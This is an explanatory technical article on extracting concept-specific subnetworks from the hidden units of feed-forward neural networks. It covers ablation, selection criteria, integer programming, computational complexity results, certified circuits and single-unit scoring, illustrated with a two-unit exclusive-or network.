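# Extracting concept-specific subnetworks from the hidden units of feed-forward neural networks

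## Hidden units, concepts and subnetworks

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. The hidden units lie between the input and the output, and each computes one number. A large network has thousands or millions of them, and nobody decides in advance what a particular unit should respond to. Researchers who want to know how a trained network recognizes dogs, or why it mistakes some dogs for cats, can search for the hidden units and connections that matter for images of dogs but not for other inputs. The units found this way and the connections among them form a concept-specific subnetwork. Names for particular kinds of subnetwork include circuit, module, pathway and backbone.

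### Layers, weights and activations

A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer's output comes close to the answers in the training data.

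The standard textbook choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is inactive when its output is zero and active when its output is positive. Without a nonlinear function between layers, extra layers would not let the network compute anything a single linear layer couldn't, because a chain of linear functions is itself linear.

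*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), explains that the middle layers are called "hidden" because the training data show what the last layer should output, but not what the layers before it should output. Training can use the middle layers in any way that gets the final answer right, so researchers have to work out a hidden unit's role after training.

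The same chapter works through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. This is the "exclusive or" function, which no linear model can compute (the best linear fit always outputs 0.5). If the concept is "both inputs on", only the last row belongs to it. The unit h2 is active only on that row, while h1 is active whenever at least one input is on.

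A network can compute "exclusive or" without a hidden unit for "both on". For example, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) gives the correct output for all four input pairs, and both of its hidden units output zero when both inputs are on. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that the problem has several equivalent solutions, and that the initial weights affect which one training reaches. Whether a network has a unit for a concept therefore depends on its trained weights, not just on the task.

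### Hidden units in larger networks

The two-unit network is fully connected, meaning every unit receives every number from the layer before. Image classifiers are more often convolutional. In a convolutional network, a small filter slides across the picture and computes an activation at each position, producing a grid of numbers called a channel or feature map. Most researchers treat the whole channel as one unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used "unit" for both single elements of fully connected networks and entire feature maps.

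Deciding whether a channel responded to a picture requires reducing its grid of activations to one number. Morcos and colleagues averaged over the grid, while Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used the peak in one of their tests. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and found that channel 150 of its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes. On a separate set of labelled pictures, checking whether the channel's peak exceeded 23.4 distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). The network's training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane".

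Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. The hidden units discussed here are those of the MLP. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) defines a neuron as one such unit, which outputs one number at one position.

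The point in the MLP where activations are read affects how easily they can be interpreted. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, read them just after the nonlinear function, before the next weight matrix mixes them. Because the nonlinear function acts on each unit's value separately, there is some reason to treat each activation as meaningful on its own. That reason is much weaker after the mixing. They also count the same unit at two token positions as two separate elements, so their subnetworks can differ between positions.

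Many newer networks replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU and Swish. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes both. These functions can output negative values for some inputs, so "active" no longer simply means "above zero", and the researcher has to choose a threshold.

### Defining a concept by examples

In this line of work, a user defines a concept by supplying a set of example inputs. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of "curly", which a user could define with pictures of hairstyles and textures. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the pictures need not come from its training data.

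A concept can also be a type of error that the network makes. Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Identification and Uses of Deep Learning Backbones via Pattern Mining*, look for a "concept backbone", a connected group of hidden units that often activate together on some group of inputs. The inputs can be cases of "class x being predicted as class y", such as dogs that the network mistakes for cats. To collect them, a user has to run the network on labelled pictures and keep the ones it gets wrong in that way. A retrained network would make somewhat different mistakes, so the concept would have different members.

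Positive examples alone do not determine a concept. A set of dog pictures is also a set of animal pictures, and possibly a set of pictures with grass in them. The user therefore also needs a contrast set of inputs that do not belong to the concept. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) shows that contrast helps vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. It gave the models one positive example, such as a camel with a feathery texture and a plain pattern. The concept could be the shape, the texture or the pattern. Adding a horse and a pig with the same texture and pattern as negative examples leaves only the camel shape. The models scored at most 0.58 when they had only the positive example or only the negatives, and improved when they had both. They were learning a concept from pictures, not searching for hidden units, but the ambiguity is the same.

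The choice of contrast set also matters in the two-unit network. If the contrast set for "both inputs on" contained only the case where both are off, h1 would look like a perfect detector, with an activation of 2 on the concept and 0 on the contrast. It stops looking like one only when the contrast set includes the cases where just one input is on.

The best contrast set depends on what the user wants to know. Kim and colleagues used random photographs for some purposes and rival concepts for others, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. For dogs mistaken for cats, a contrast set of random pictures would probably turn up many ordinary dog units, since every image in the group shows a dog. Correctly classified dogs should do better at isolating whatever goes wrong.

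### The task

Given a trained network, a set of inputs that define a concept, and a contrast set, the problem is to find the hidden units and connections that serve the concept but not the contrast set.

Researchers define a connection differently. Livanos and Davidson count any nonzero weight between two units as a connection, and they require a connected subnetwork with at least one unit in every layer. Nearly every weight in an ordinary fully connected network is nonzero, so requiring connectedness rules out very little. Arora and colleagues score each connection by how strongly one unit influences another, and the score can change with the input.

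The word "serve" has a bigger ambiguity, because it could cover only the unit that detects the concept or everything that produces the network's answer on it. In the two-unit network, h2 detects "both inputs on", so the first meaning selects h2 with its incoming and outgoing connections. The second meaning also includes h1, because the output on that input is 0 only because h1 adds 2 and h2 subtracts 2.

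Input-feature attribution, the more familiar way to explain a network, scores each feature of a single input, such as each pixel of a picture, for its part in the network's prediction. A subnetwork is instead a set of hidden units that applies to a whole group of inputs.

### Three kinds of evidence about a unit

A hidden unit can be active on a concept, it can contribute to the output, and the output can change when someone ablates it, that is, replaces its activation with some other value. People often run these together. For the two-unit network with both inputs on, they come apart:

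| | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with both inputs on | 2 | 1 |
| Highest activation on the contrast set | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to y with both inputs on | +2 | −2 |
| y after setting the unit to zero (y was 0) | −2 | 2 |

Activity is the easiest to measure, since it only requires running the network and recording activations, but it is also the weakest evidence. If the weight from h2 to the output were 0 instead of −2, h2 would have exactly the same activations but no effect on the output. Bau and colleagues raise this concern about a unit that activates on trees, which might have a causal role in the network or might be a spurious correlation. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), likewise separates methods that match a concept to a unit's activations from methods that intervene.

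A unit can also carry information about a concept without being active when the concept is present. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with units that activate when a concept is absent. In one of its experiments, a network appeared to treat the lack of a colourful patch as a sign of the class "malignant". Explanations of the unaltered malignant images showed no strong inhibition, but inserting a patch into one of them produced a marked inhibitory response. A search for units that are active on images with patches could miss a unit that activates when patches are absent.

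A unit's contribution depends on what happens downstream as well as on its activation. For a unit that feeds straight into the output, the contribution is the activation times the outgoing weight, so h2, with an activation of 1 and a weight of −2, contributes −2. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out the general problem that ReLU units can have a negative influence even though their activations are never negative. Deeper in a network, a common estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. This estimate can fail badly when a unit has already pushed the output to its maximum, because the gradient is then zero and so is the estimated contribution, even though the output would fall without the unit.

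Dhamdhere and colleagues also checked how well such measures agree with ablation. On 100 photographs, they compared each channel's score with the drop in the network's score for its predicted label when they removed that channel. Activation had almost no relation to the drop, with a correlation of 0.07, while activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92. They warn that this test favors activation times gradient, because removing one channel at a time is nearly the same operation as taking a gradient.

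Ablation is the most direct of the three, but its result depends on the replacement value. The simplest choice is zero, and another is the unit's average over a dataset. A survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), adds "optimal ablation", which uses whatever constant least harms the network's performance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives each unit the value it had on an alternative input. The paper's reason is that zero can lie outside the range a language model normally produces, so performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes the opposite intervention, setting units to a value near the top of their usual range to see whether the concept gets stronger.

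Setting a unit to zero isn't always more damaging than setting it to its average. Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage in their convolutional networks, and the two-unit network suggests how this can happen. Fixing h2 at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, changes the output on all four, including the three where h2 was zero. Fixing it at zero changes the output only when both inputs are on.

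The choice of what to measure after ablation matters just as much. Morcos and colleagues measured harm over all classes together and found that units selective for one class were often unimportant. In a small digit classifier, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from ablating it was only 0.095. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported in response that removing a selective unit can cause a large drop in accuracy for one specific class. Results from Bau and colleagues support this. When they set 4 of the 512 channels in one layer to zero, their network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With 20 channels set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The per-class measurement is therefore the relevant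 one for concept-specific subnetworks.

Ablating a relevant unit can also have little effect, because other units do the same job. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a unit that separates grammatical words like "the" from content words barely changed a language model's predictions. The proposed explanation is that training had spread the feature over many units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a related effect in a small digit classifier, where removing two units together sometimes did more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone.

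Removing units together can also do less harm than removing them one at a time. When both inputs are on, zeroing either hidden unit of the two-unit network gives a wrong output, but zeroing both gives the right one, 0. This is only because a network with no working hidden units outputs 0 for every input.

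## Criteria for choosing a subnetwork, and the cost of meeting them

A search for a concept's hidden units needs a rule for comparing sets of units. Several rules are possible, and they conflict. Livanos and Davidson illustrate this with definitions of "dog". "A domesticated four-legged animal with a tail" covers every dog, but it also covers other animals. Adding "with a long snout" excludes some of those animals, but it also excludes pugs and bulldogs. A definition that gets every case right tends to be long.

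### The criteria

Let C be the set of inputs that define the concept, D the contrast set, A(x) the set of hidden units active on an input x, and S a candidate subnetwork.

| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coverage | S ⊆ A(x) for most or all x in C |
| Specificity | S ⊆ A(x) for few or no x in D |
| Distinctness | S shares few or no units with the subnetworks of other concepts |
| Conciseness | S has few units |
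| Connectivity | A path of nonzero weights inside S joins every two units of S |
| Presence in every layer | S has at least one unit in each hidden layer |
| Sufficiency | With everything outside S ablated, the output on C stays the same |
| Necessity | With S ablated, the output on C changes |

Coverage and specificity are the same measurement on two sets of inputs. If the concept is dogs, a subnetwork with poor coverage describes only some dogs, and one with poor specificity could be a subnetwork for animals, or for photographs in general.

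In the table, S is active only when all its units are. Adding a unit can therefore lower coverage or improve specificity, but never the reverse. If one active unit were enough, both effects would reverse, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. Livanos and Davidson use the strict rule in their formal problem. In their experiments, they count an input as covered if it activates some connected part of the backbone that reaches every layer, which is easier to satisfy.

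Distinctness measures whether subnetworks share units, and specificity measures how a subnetwork responds to inputs from outside its concept. Authors often conflate the two. Livanos and Davidson, for example, want a backbone to be distinct from opposing concepts. In one place they explain this as covering few inputs from other categories, which is specificity, but their formal constraint is that no two backbones share a unit, which is distinctness.

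Distinctness and specificity do not imply each other. If two units are active on every photograph, assigning one to "dog" and the other to "cat" gives distinct subnetworks that are not specific to either animal. If dogs activate units a and b while cats activate b and c, the subnetworks {a, b} and {b, c} share a unit, but each is active as a whole only on its own animal.

Conciseness excludes the trivial answer of choosing the entire network, which explains nothing even though it is always sufficient, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Connectivity and presence in every layer matter if the subnetwork is supposed to show how information gets from the input to the output. Without these requirements, the answer could be a few units in the last hidden layer, with none of the units that feed them. That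 would be fine for someone who only wants a detector. It might even be better, because a concept that takes shape only in the later layers has no specific units in the early ones, so requiring units from every layer adds generic ones.

Sufficiency and necessity concern effects rather than activity, and both depend on which inputs the test includes. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example, although it removes parts of the input rather than hidden units. A digit classifier reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out inputs, eleven blocks are enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4^16 possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, it takes fifteen. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in blocks the smaller set leaves out but receive different predictions.

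Necessity also has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, ablating S changes the full network's output. In the stronger form, S shares at least one unit with every sufficient subnetwork, so ablating S leaves no sufficient subnetwork intact as a backup. Adolfi and colleagues reserve the name "necessary circuit" for sets that meet the stronger condition.

### The criteria in the two-unit network

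In the "exclusive or" network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. The concept is again "both inputs on", for which y should be 0. The other three input pairs form the contrast set. Ablating a unit means setting it to zero.

| Subnetwork | Active on the concept | Active on the contrast set | y with only this subnetwork | y without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | yes | 2 of 3 inputs | 2 | −2 |
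| h2 | yes | 0 of 3 inputs | −2 | 2 |
| h1 and h2 | yes | 0 of 3 inputs | 0 | 0 |

Unit h1 covers the concept but is not specific. Unit h2 covers the concept, is specific, and is necessary, since removing it gives an output of 2 instead of 0. But h2 is not sufficient, because keeping only h2 gives −2. Of h1, h2, and the pair, only the pair is sufficient. By the strict rule the pair is also specific, since both units are active only when both inputs are on.

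The pair fails the necessity test because zeroing both units happens to give the right output. For the same reason, the empty subnetwork counts as "sufficient" for this concept. Replacing each unit with its average over the four inputs (1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2) avoids both problems, since the output with both units ablated is then 0.5. Testing the contrast inputs as well also avoids them.

Sufficiency and distinctness conflict in this network. The concept "exactly one input on" needs h1, the only unit active on it. A nonempty sufficient subnetwork for "both inputs on" must contain both h1 and h2. The two concepts therefore cannot have sufficient subnetworks that are completely distinct, unless one subnetwork is empty. In any network that reuses units across concepts, requiring complete distinctness means giving up sufficiency.

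### Livanos and Davidson's integer programme

Livanos and Davidson turn some of the criteria into an integer programme, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. Each unknown is 0 or 1, depending on whether a backbone includes a particular unit.

They first decide which units each input activates. A unit's influence on an input is the absolute value of its activation times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the r most influential units count as active, with r depending on the application. Write N(i, j) for the units that example j of concept i activates, and R(i) for the backbone of concept i. The programme minimizes the total number of units in all the backbones, subject to four constraints:

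- Complete coverage: R(i) ⊆ N(i, j) for every example j of concept i.
- Orthogonality: R(i) and R(k) have no unit in common when i and k are different concepts.
- Layer inclusion: R(i) contains at least one unit from every layer.
- Connectivity: a path of nonzero weights through R(i) joins every two of its units.

Livanos and Davidson call this a "set cover style" problem. Classic set cover requires at least one chosen item to cover each example, but complete coverage is much stricter because every chosen unit must be active on every example. The backbone can therefore contain only units that are active on all the examples, and there may be none. In one of their illustrations, with eight units and five examples, four units clearly summarize the concept and are each active on four of the five examples. No unit is active on all five, so the strict programme has no solution.

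Layer inclusion rules out the empty set, which satisfies the first two constraints and would otherwise be the smallest solution for every concept.

In a fully connected network with no zero weights, any choice of one unit per layer is connected, and a second unit in a layer only adds to the total. The best solution, if there is one, therefore has exactly one unit per layer for each concept. Within each layer, giving every concept a different unit from among those active on all its examples is a standard matching problem, which fast algorithms can solve. The strict programme is therefore easy to solve for a dense network, but it gives each concept only a chain of units active on all its examples, with no preference for the units that matter most to the concept.

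The programme also has no term for a contrast set, so if "both inputs on" is the only concept, h1 and h2 score equally well as backbones for the two-unit network. Adding a backbone for "exactly one input on" happens to force the right choice, because that backbone has to use h1. If two units were active on every input, orthogonality would assign one to each concept, and neither backbone would be specific to its concept. Units with very large weights could easily end up in this position, because the influence score multiplies activation by the size of the weights.

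The relaxed programme lets a backbone miss some examples and share some units. As Livanos and Davidson describe it, concept i may leave δ(i) examples uncovered and have γ(i) units in common with other backbones, with limits p1 and p2 on the totals. Their printed inequalities are hard to square with this description, since they subtract sets of units where the description counts examples. A version that follows the description would be:

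- R(i) ⊆ N(i, j) for all but at most δ(i) of the examples j.
- R(i) and R(k) have at most γ(i) units in common.
- The sum of all δ(i) is below p1, and the sum of all γ(i) is below p2.
- Layer inclusion and connectivity apply as before.

If a backbone is allowed to miss some examples, choosing each layer's unit separately no longer works. Two units that are each active on 80% of the examples may be inactive on different ones, so the best unit in one layer depends on the units chosen in the others.

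For a birdsong detector with fully connected layers of 256 and 32 units, Livanos and Davidson loosened the relaxed programme's limits until a solver could finish within 24 hours. The resulting backbones covered about 60% of the examples and overlapped by 30%. Their pattern-mining heuristic took an average of 12 minutes and did better on both measures. For a face classifier with 230 hidden units, the programme took only 30 minutes. Its backbones covered 72% of the examples, compared with 64.5% for the heuristic, and overlapped by 55%. The two networks are similar in size, but the birdsong data had over 10,000 training recordings and the face data far fewer pictures, which may explain much of the difference in running time.

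Livanos and Davidson also state a theorem that the connected problem is intractable. They give the proof in a separate online supplement and do not name a complexity class in the paper. Because the strict version is easy when all weights are nonzero, a hardness proof for it would have to use networks with many zero weights.

### How hard the search is

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, so NP would equal P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists.

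Adolfi and colleagues worked out the computational complexity of many versions of the search. They considered fully connected networks, treated each unit as an element, and ablated units by setting them to zero.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at least k units, each active on all of one set of inputs and on none of another | Polynomial time |
| Find a sufficient subnetwork of at most u units for one input | NP-complete |
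| Find one that is sufficient for all possible inputs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u units whose ablation changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
| Find at most k units that include a member of every sufficient subnetwork | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient subnetwork for one input, and one unit it cannot do without | Polynomial time |

The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Its problems involve deciding whether something exists that works in every case, such as a subnetwork that matches the full network on every possible input. Checking a proposed subnetwork on a single input takes one run of the subnetwork, but checking it on every input is hard because there are so many.

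Coverage and specificity take little computation for single units because a program can judge each unit separately, by running the network on both sets of inputs and comparing the activations with a threshold. The problem becomes computationally hard again when a set of units has to be specific only as a whole. Suppose some units are active on every example of the concept, and each is also active on part of the contrast set. Finding the fewest units such that every contrast input leaves at least one of them inactive is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. But a greedy algorithm gets within a logarithmic factor of the smallest answer, so this is one of the less difficult cases.

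Sufficiency is harder because units can compensate for one another, as h1 and h2 do, so testing them one at a time doesn't reveal which groups are sufficient. Finding a small sufficient subnetwork stays hard even when the network's depth, the number of inputs and outputs, and the size of the subnetwork are all small. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of units of the smallest one. Counting the sufficient subnetworks, which would indicate how likely a search is to find one, is also hard.

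Adolfi and colleagues offer a more modest target, a "quasi-minimal" circuit. It is sufficient and has at least one known unit whose removal breaks it, but it may contain any number of useless units. If the units are removed one after another in some order, the output must break at some step, because the full network gives the right output and, barring accidents like the one above, the empty network doesn't. A binary search finds such a step in only about 20 tests for a million units.

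They argue that this explains the mixed record of circuit-discovery heuristics. A common method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Because this method runs in polynomial time, it probably can't solve the hard problems in general, but it can find quasi-minimal circuits, which share some of the useful properties of minimal ones. These circuits can also contain many unnecessary components and can match the network only on the test inputs.

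All these results are about the worst case, and some of the proofs use specially constructed networks with binary inputs and outputs. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence is against it. That evidence is indirect, since a heuristic can also do badly on an easy problem. Because the single-input problem is NP-complete, a program can translate it into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which often handles large formulas well despite the worst case.

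### The same question about input features

A similar theory exists for explanations in terms of input features. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal's classifier that rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.

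They proved that deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected networks. This is harder than finding a small sufficient subnetwork for one input, because an ablated hidden unit has one fixed value and running the network once shows whether the remaining units are sufficient. A left-out feature can take any value, and even checking a given set of features is coNP-complete, which means that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. For a perceptron with no hidden layer, both checking a set and deciding whether a small enough one exists take polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that one hidden layer is enough to make finding a small sufficient reason NP-hard.

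A small subnetwork that is sufficient for all inputs is harder to find than one that is sufficient for a single input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the reverse is true for the smallest sufficient set of input features in neural networks. When every combination of feature values is possible, the smallest set that is sufficient for all inputs is unique and consists of exactly the features that can change the output on some input. However, Simas proved that checking whether even one feature can be removed can be coNP-complete.

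Simas also shows that uniqueness can fail when some combinations of feature values never occur. If the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), either feature alone determines the answer. Hidden units normally have some combinations of activations that never occur, because they all depend on the same input. In the two-unit network, for example, h2 is never active without h1. A concept may therefore have several equally small subnetworks.

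### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, and that these results have now lost their premise.

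NP-hardness and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness describe how hard a problem is relative to other problems, so they are evidence of intractability only under assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Simas's limits on approximation assume only P ≠ NP. The 2024 preprint by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham lists two assumptions, P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1]. FPT ≠ W[1] means, roughly, that for some problems no algorithm can confine the exponential part of the running time to a small parameter. The proof for sufficient subnetworks builds on one such problem, finding k points in a graph that are all linked to each other.

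The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1], which the hypothesis implied, but does not disprove FPT ≠ W[1] itself. The claim that shallow networks or small subnetworks don't make the search easier therefore has somewhat less support than before. The basic NP-hardness is unaffected.

The new algorithm won't speed up any real search either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

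### Circuits with guarantees

Most searches test sufficiency on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove it for continuous regions, using software that verifies properties of neural networks. They offer two kinds of guarantee:

- An input-robust circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a small neighbourhood of some reference inputs. Units outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.
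- A patching-robust circuit stays within δ on the reference inputs themselves, whatever values the outside units take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values.

They certify an input-robust circuit by placing a copy of it next to the full network and feeding both the same input. The verifier bounds the difference between the two outputs over the whole neighbourhood. For patching robustness, the full network receives a separate input, and its activations replace those of the missing units in the copy.

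The search is greedy. It starts with the full network, tests the removal of each component in turn, and keeps every removal that passes. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests sampled inputs with one that requires a proof. A component was a single unit in the digit classifier and a convolutional filter in the other networks. "Robust" is the share of 100 circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood.

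| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, and on average they need at most about three more components than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits fail on some input very close to the ones that produced them, but the sampled search is faster, taking under a second. The patching results are similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met the stricter standard, while certified circuits took up to 90 minutes each.

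A certified circuit may still be larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network that takes inputs x1 and x2 and outputs the exclusive or (⊕) of six components: v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = 0. Equal components cancel, so the output is x2.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | All six (v1 is essential, v6 is useless) |
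| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit anywhere in the network is smaller | v1 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal because v2 and v3 cancel. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. The two-unit network has the same problem on "both inputs on", where a greedy search with zero ablation keeps both h1 and h2, although removing both leaves the output at 0.

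Such traps disappear if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. One greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together are monotonic under two conditions. The region for the patched values must include the region for the inputs, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs in that larger region. The second condition is hard to meet. In the two-unit network, taking h1 = 0 from one input and h2 = 1 from another gives a combination that no input produces.

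Finding the smallest circuit of all requires blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Any valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest set that does this, called a minimum hitting set, can't be larger than the smallest valid circuit, so its size is a lower bound. Bassan and colleagues used the same idea for input features, with the example of {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single number appears in all three sets, but each set contains 2 or 4, so the bound is two.

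Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete in general, but solvers can often find one in practice. Hadad and colleagues computed the bound from a list of blocking sets of up to three components. In some runs the greedy circuit was exactly as large as the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. In others the hitting set passed the verifier, so it was a smallest circuit. The quasi-minimal search was the fastest method but stopped at larger circuits, and the hitting-set method was the slowest.

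The networks in these experiments are standard image models from verification research, and the certified circuits averaged between 5 and 66 components. The best verifiers can handle models with around a million parameters, but transformers remain difficult. The guarantees are also too narrow for a user studying a concept, because they cover only small neighbourhoods around particular pictures, and "dog" includes pictures far from all of the examples. They also certify only sufficiency, so a certified circuit for dogs could be just as active on cats.

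## Scoring single units for one concept

Scoring units one at a time is much easier than searching for a whole subnetwork, so most extraction methods begin by ranking the units and keeping the best ones. The choice of score can change which units are kept.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that 19 existing methods have the same form. Each takes two lists with one entry per input, the unit's activations and the concept's labels (usually 1 for present and 0 for absent), and returns a single number. Most of these methods start from a unit and measure how well a label describes it. A user who wants the units for "dog" can use the same scores by keeping the concept fixed and comparing units.

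### Activity, detection and effect

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has three units, nicknamed grass, snout and fur after what they respond to. The network computes a dog score of 0.1 × grass + 1 × snout + 2 × fur, and it labels a picture "dog" if the score is above 8.5.

| Input | Grass unit | Snout unit | Fur unit | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 14.8 |
| Dog 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9.9 |
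| Dog 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Cat indoors | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Sheep in a field | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Car on a lawn | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The simplest ranking uses each unit's average activation on the concept. Two other common scores treat the unit as a detector:

- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, one input from the concept and one from the contrast set, in which the concept input has the higher activation. Ties count half. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.
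- Average precision sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation. At each concept input, it takes the share of inputs so far that belong to the concept, then averages these shares. The fur unit's order starts dog, dog, cat, dog, so its shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and its average precision is 0.92.

| | Grass unit | Snout unit | Fur unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation on dogs | 8 | 2 | 4.7 |
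| AUROC | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Average precision | 0.64 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Average fall in dog score when set to zero | 0.8 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Dogs the network then misses | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The grass unit is the most active, the snout unit is the best detector, and the fur unit has the largest effect on the output. But the fur unit also adds 8 points to the cat's dog score, more than it adds to dog 2's, so it isn't specific to dogs.

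Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a real case in which the most active unit was the wrong one to pick. They gave an image classifier a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog. The most active unit detected a ball, and the second most active detected a dog's head. The ball was irrelevant to the classification, so they stopped ranking by activation and looked for a small set of units S that preserves the prediction:

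minimize (p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(x) is the network's prediction for input x, p(x; S) is its prediction using only the units in S, and λ sets the penalty on size. For several examples, the first term is summed over them. If the prediction is dog 1's score and λ is 1, the best choice in the three-unit network is snout and fur, which has the lowest total, 0.64 + 4 = 4.64. The total is 8.84 for fur alone and 9 for all three units.

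This subset selection problem is NP-complete. Liu and colleagues approximated it by treating each layer separately, grouping units into channels, and letting a channel be partly included. They used gradients to estimate the effect of leaving channels out. The ball detector dropped out of the top five. Four of the five detected features such as the dog's ears and head. The fifth puzzled them until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white stripe between the eyes.

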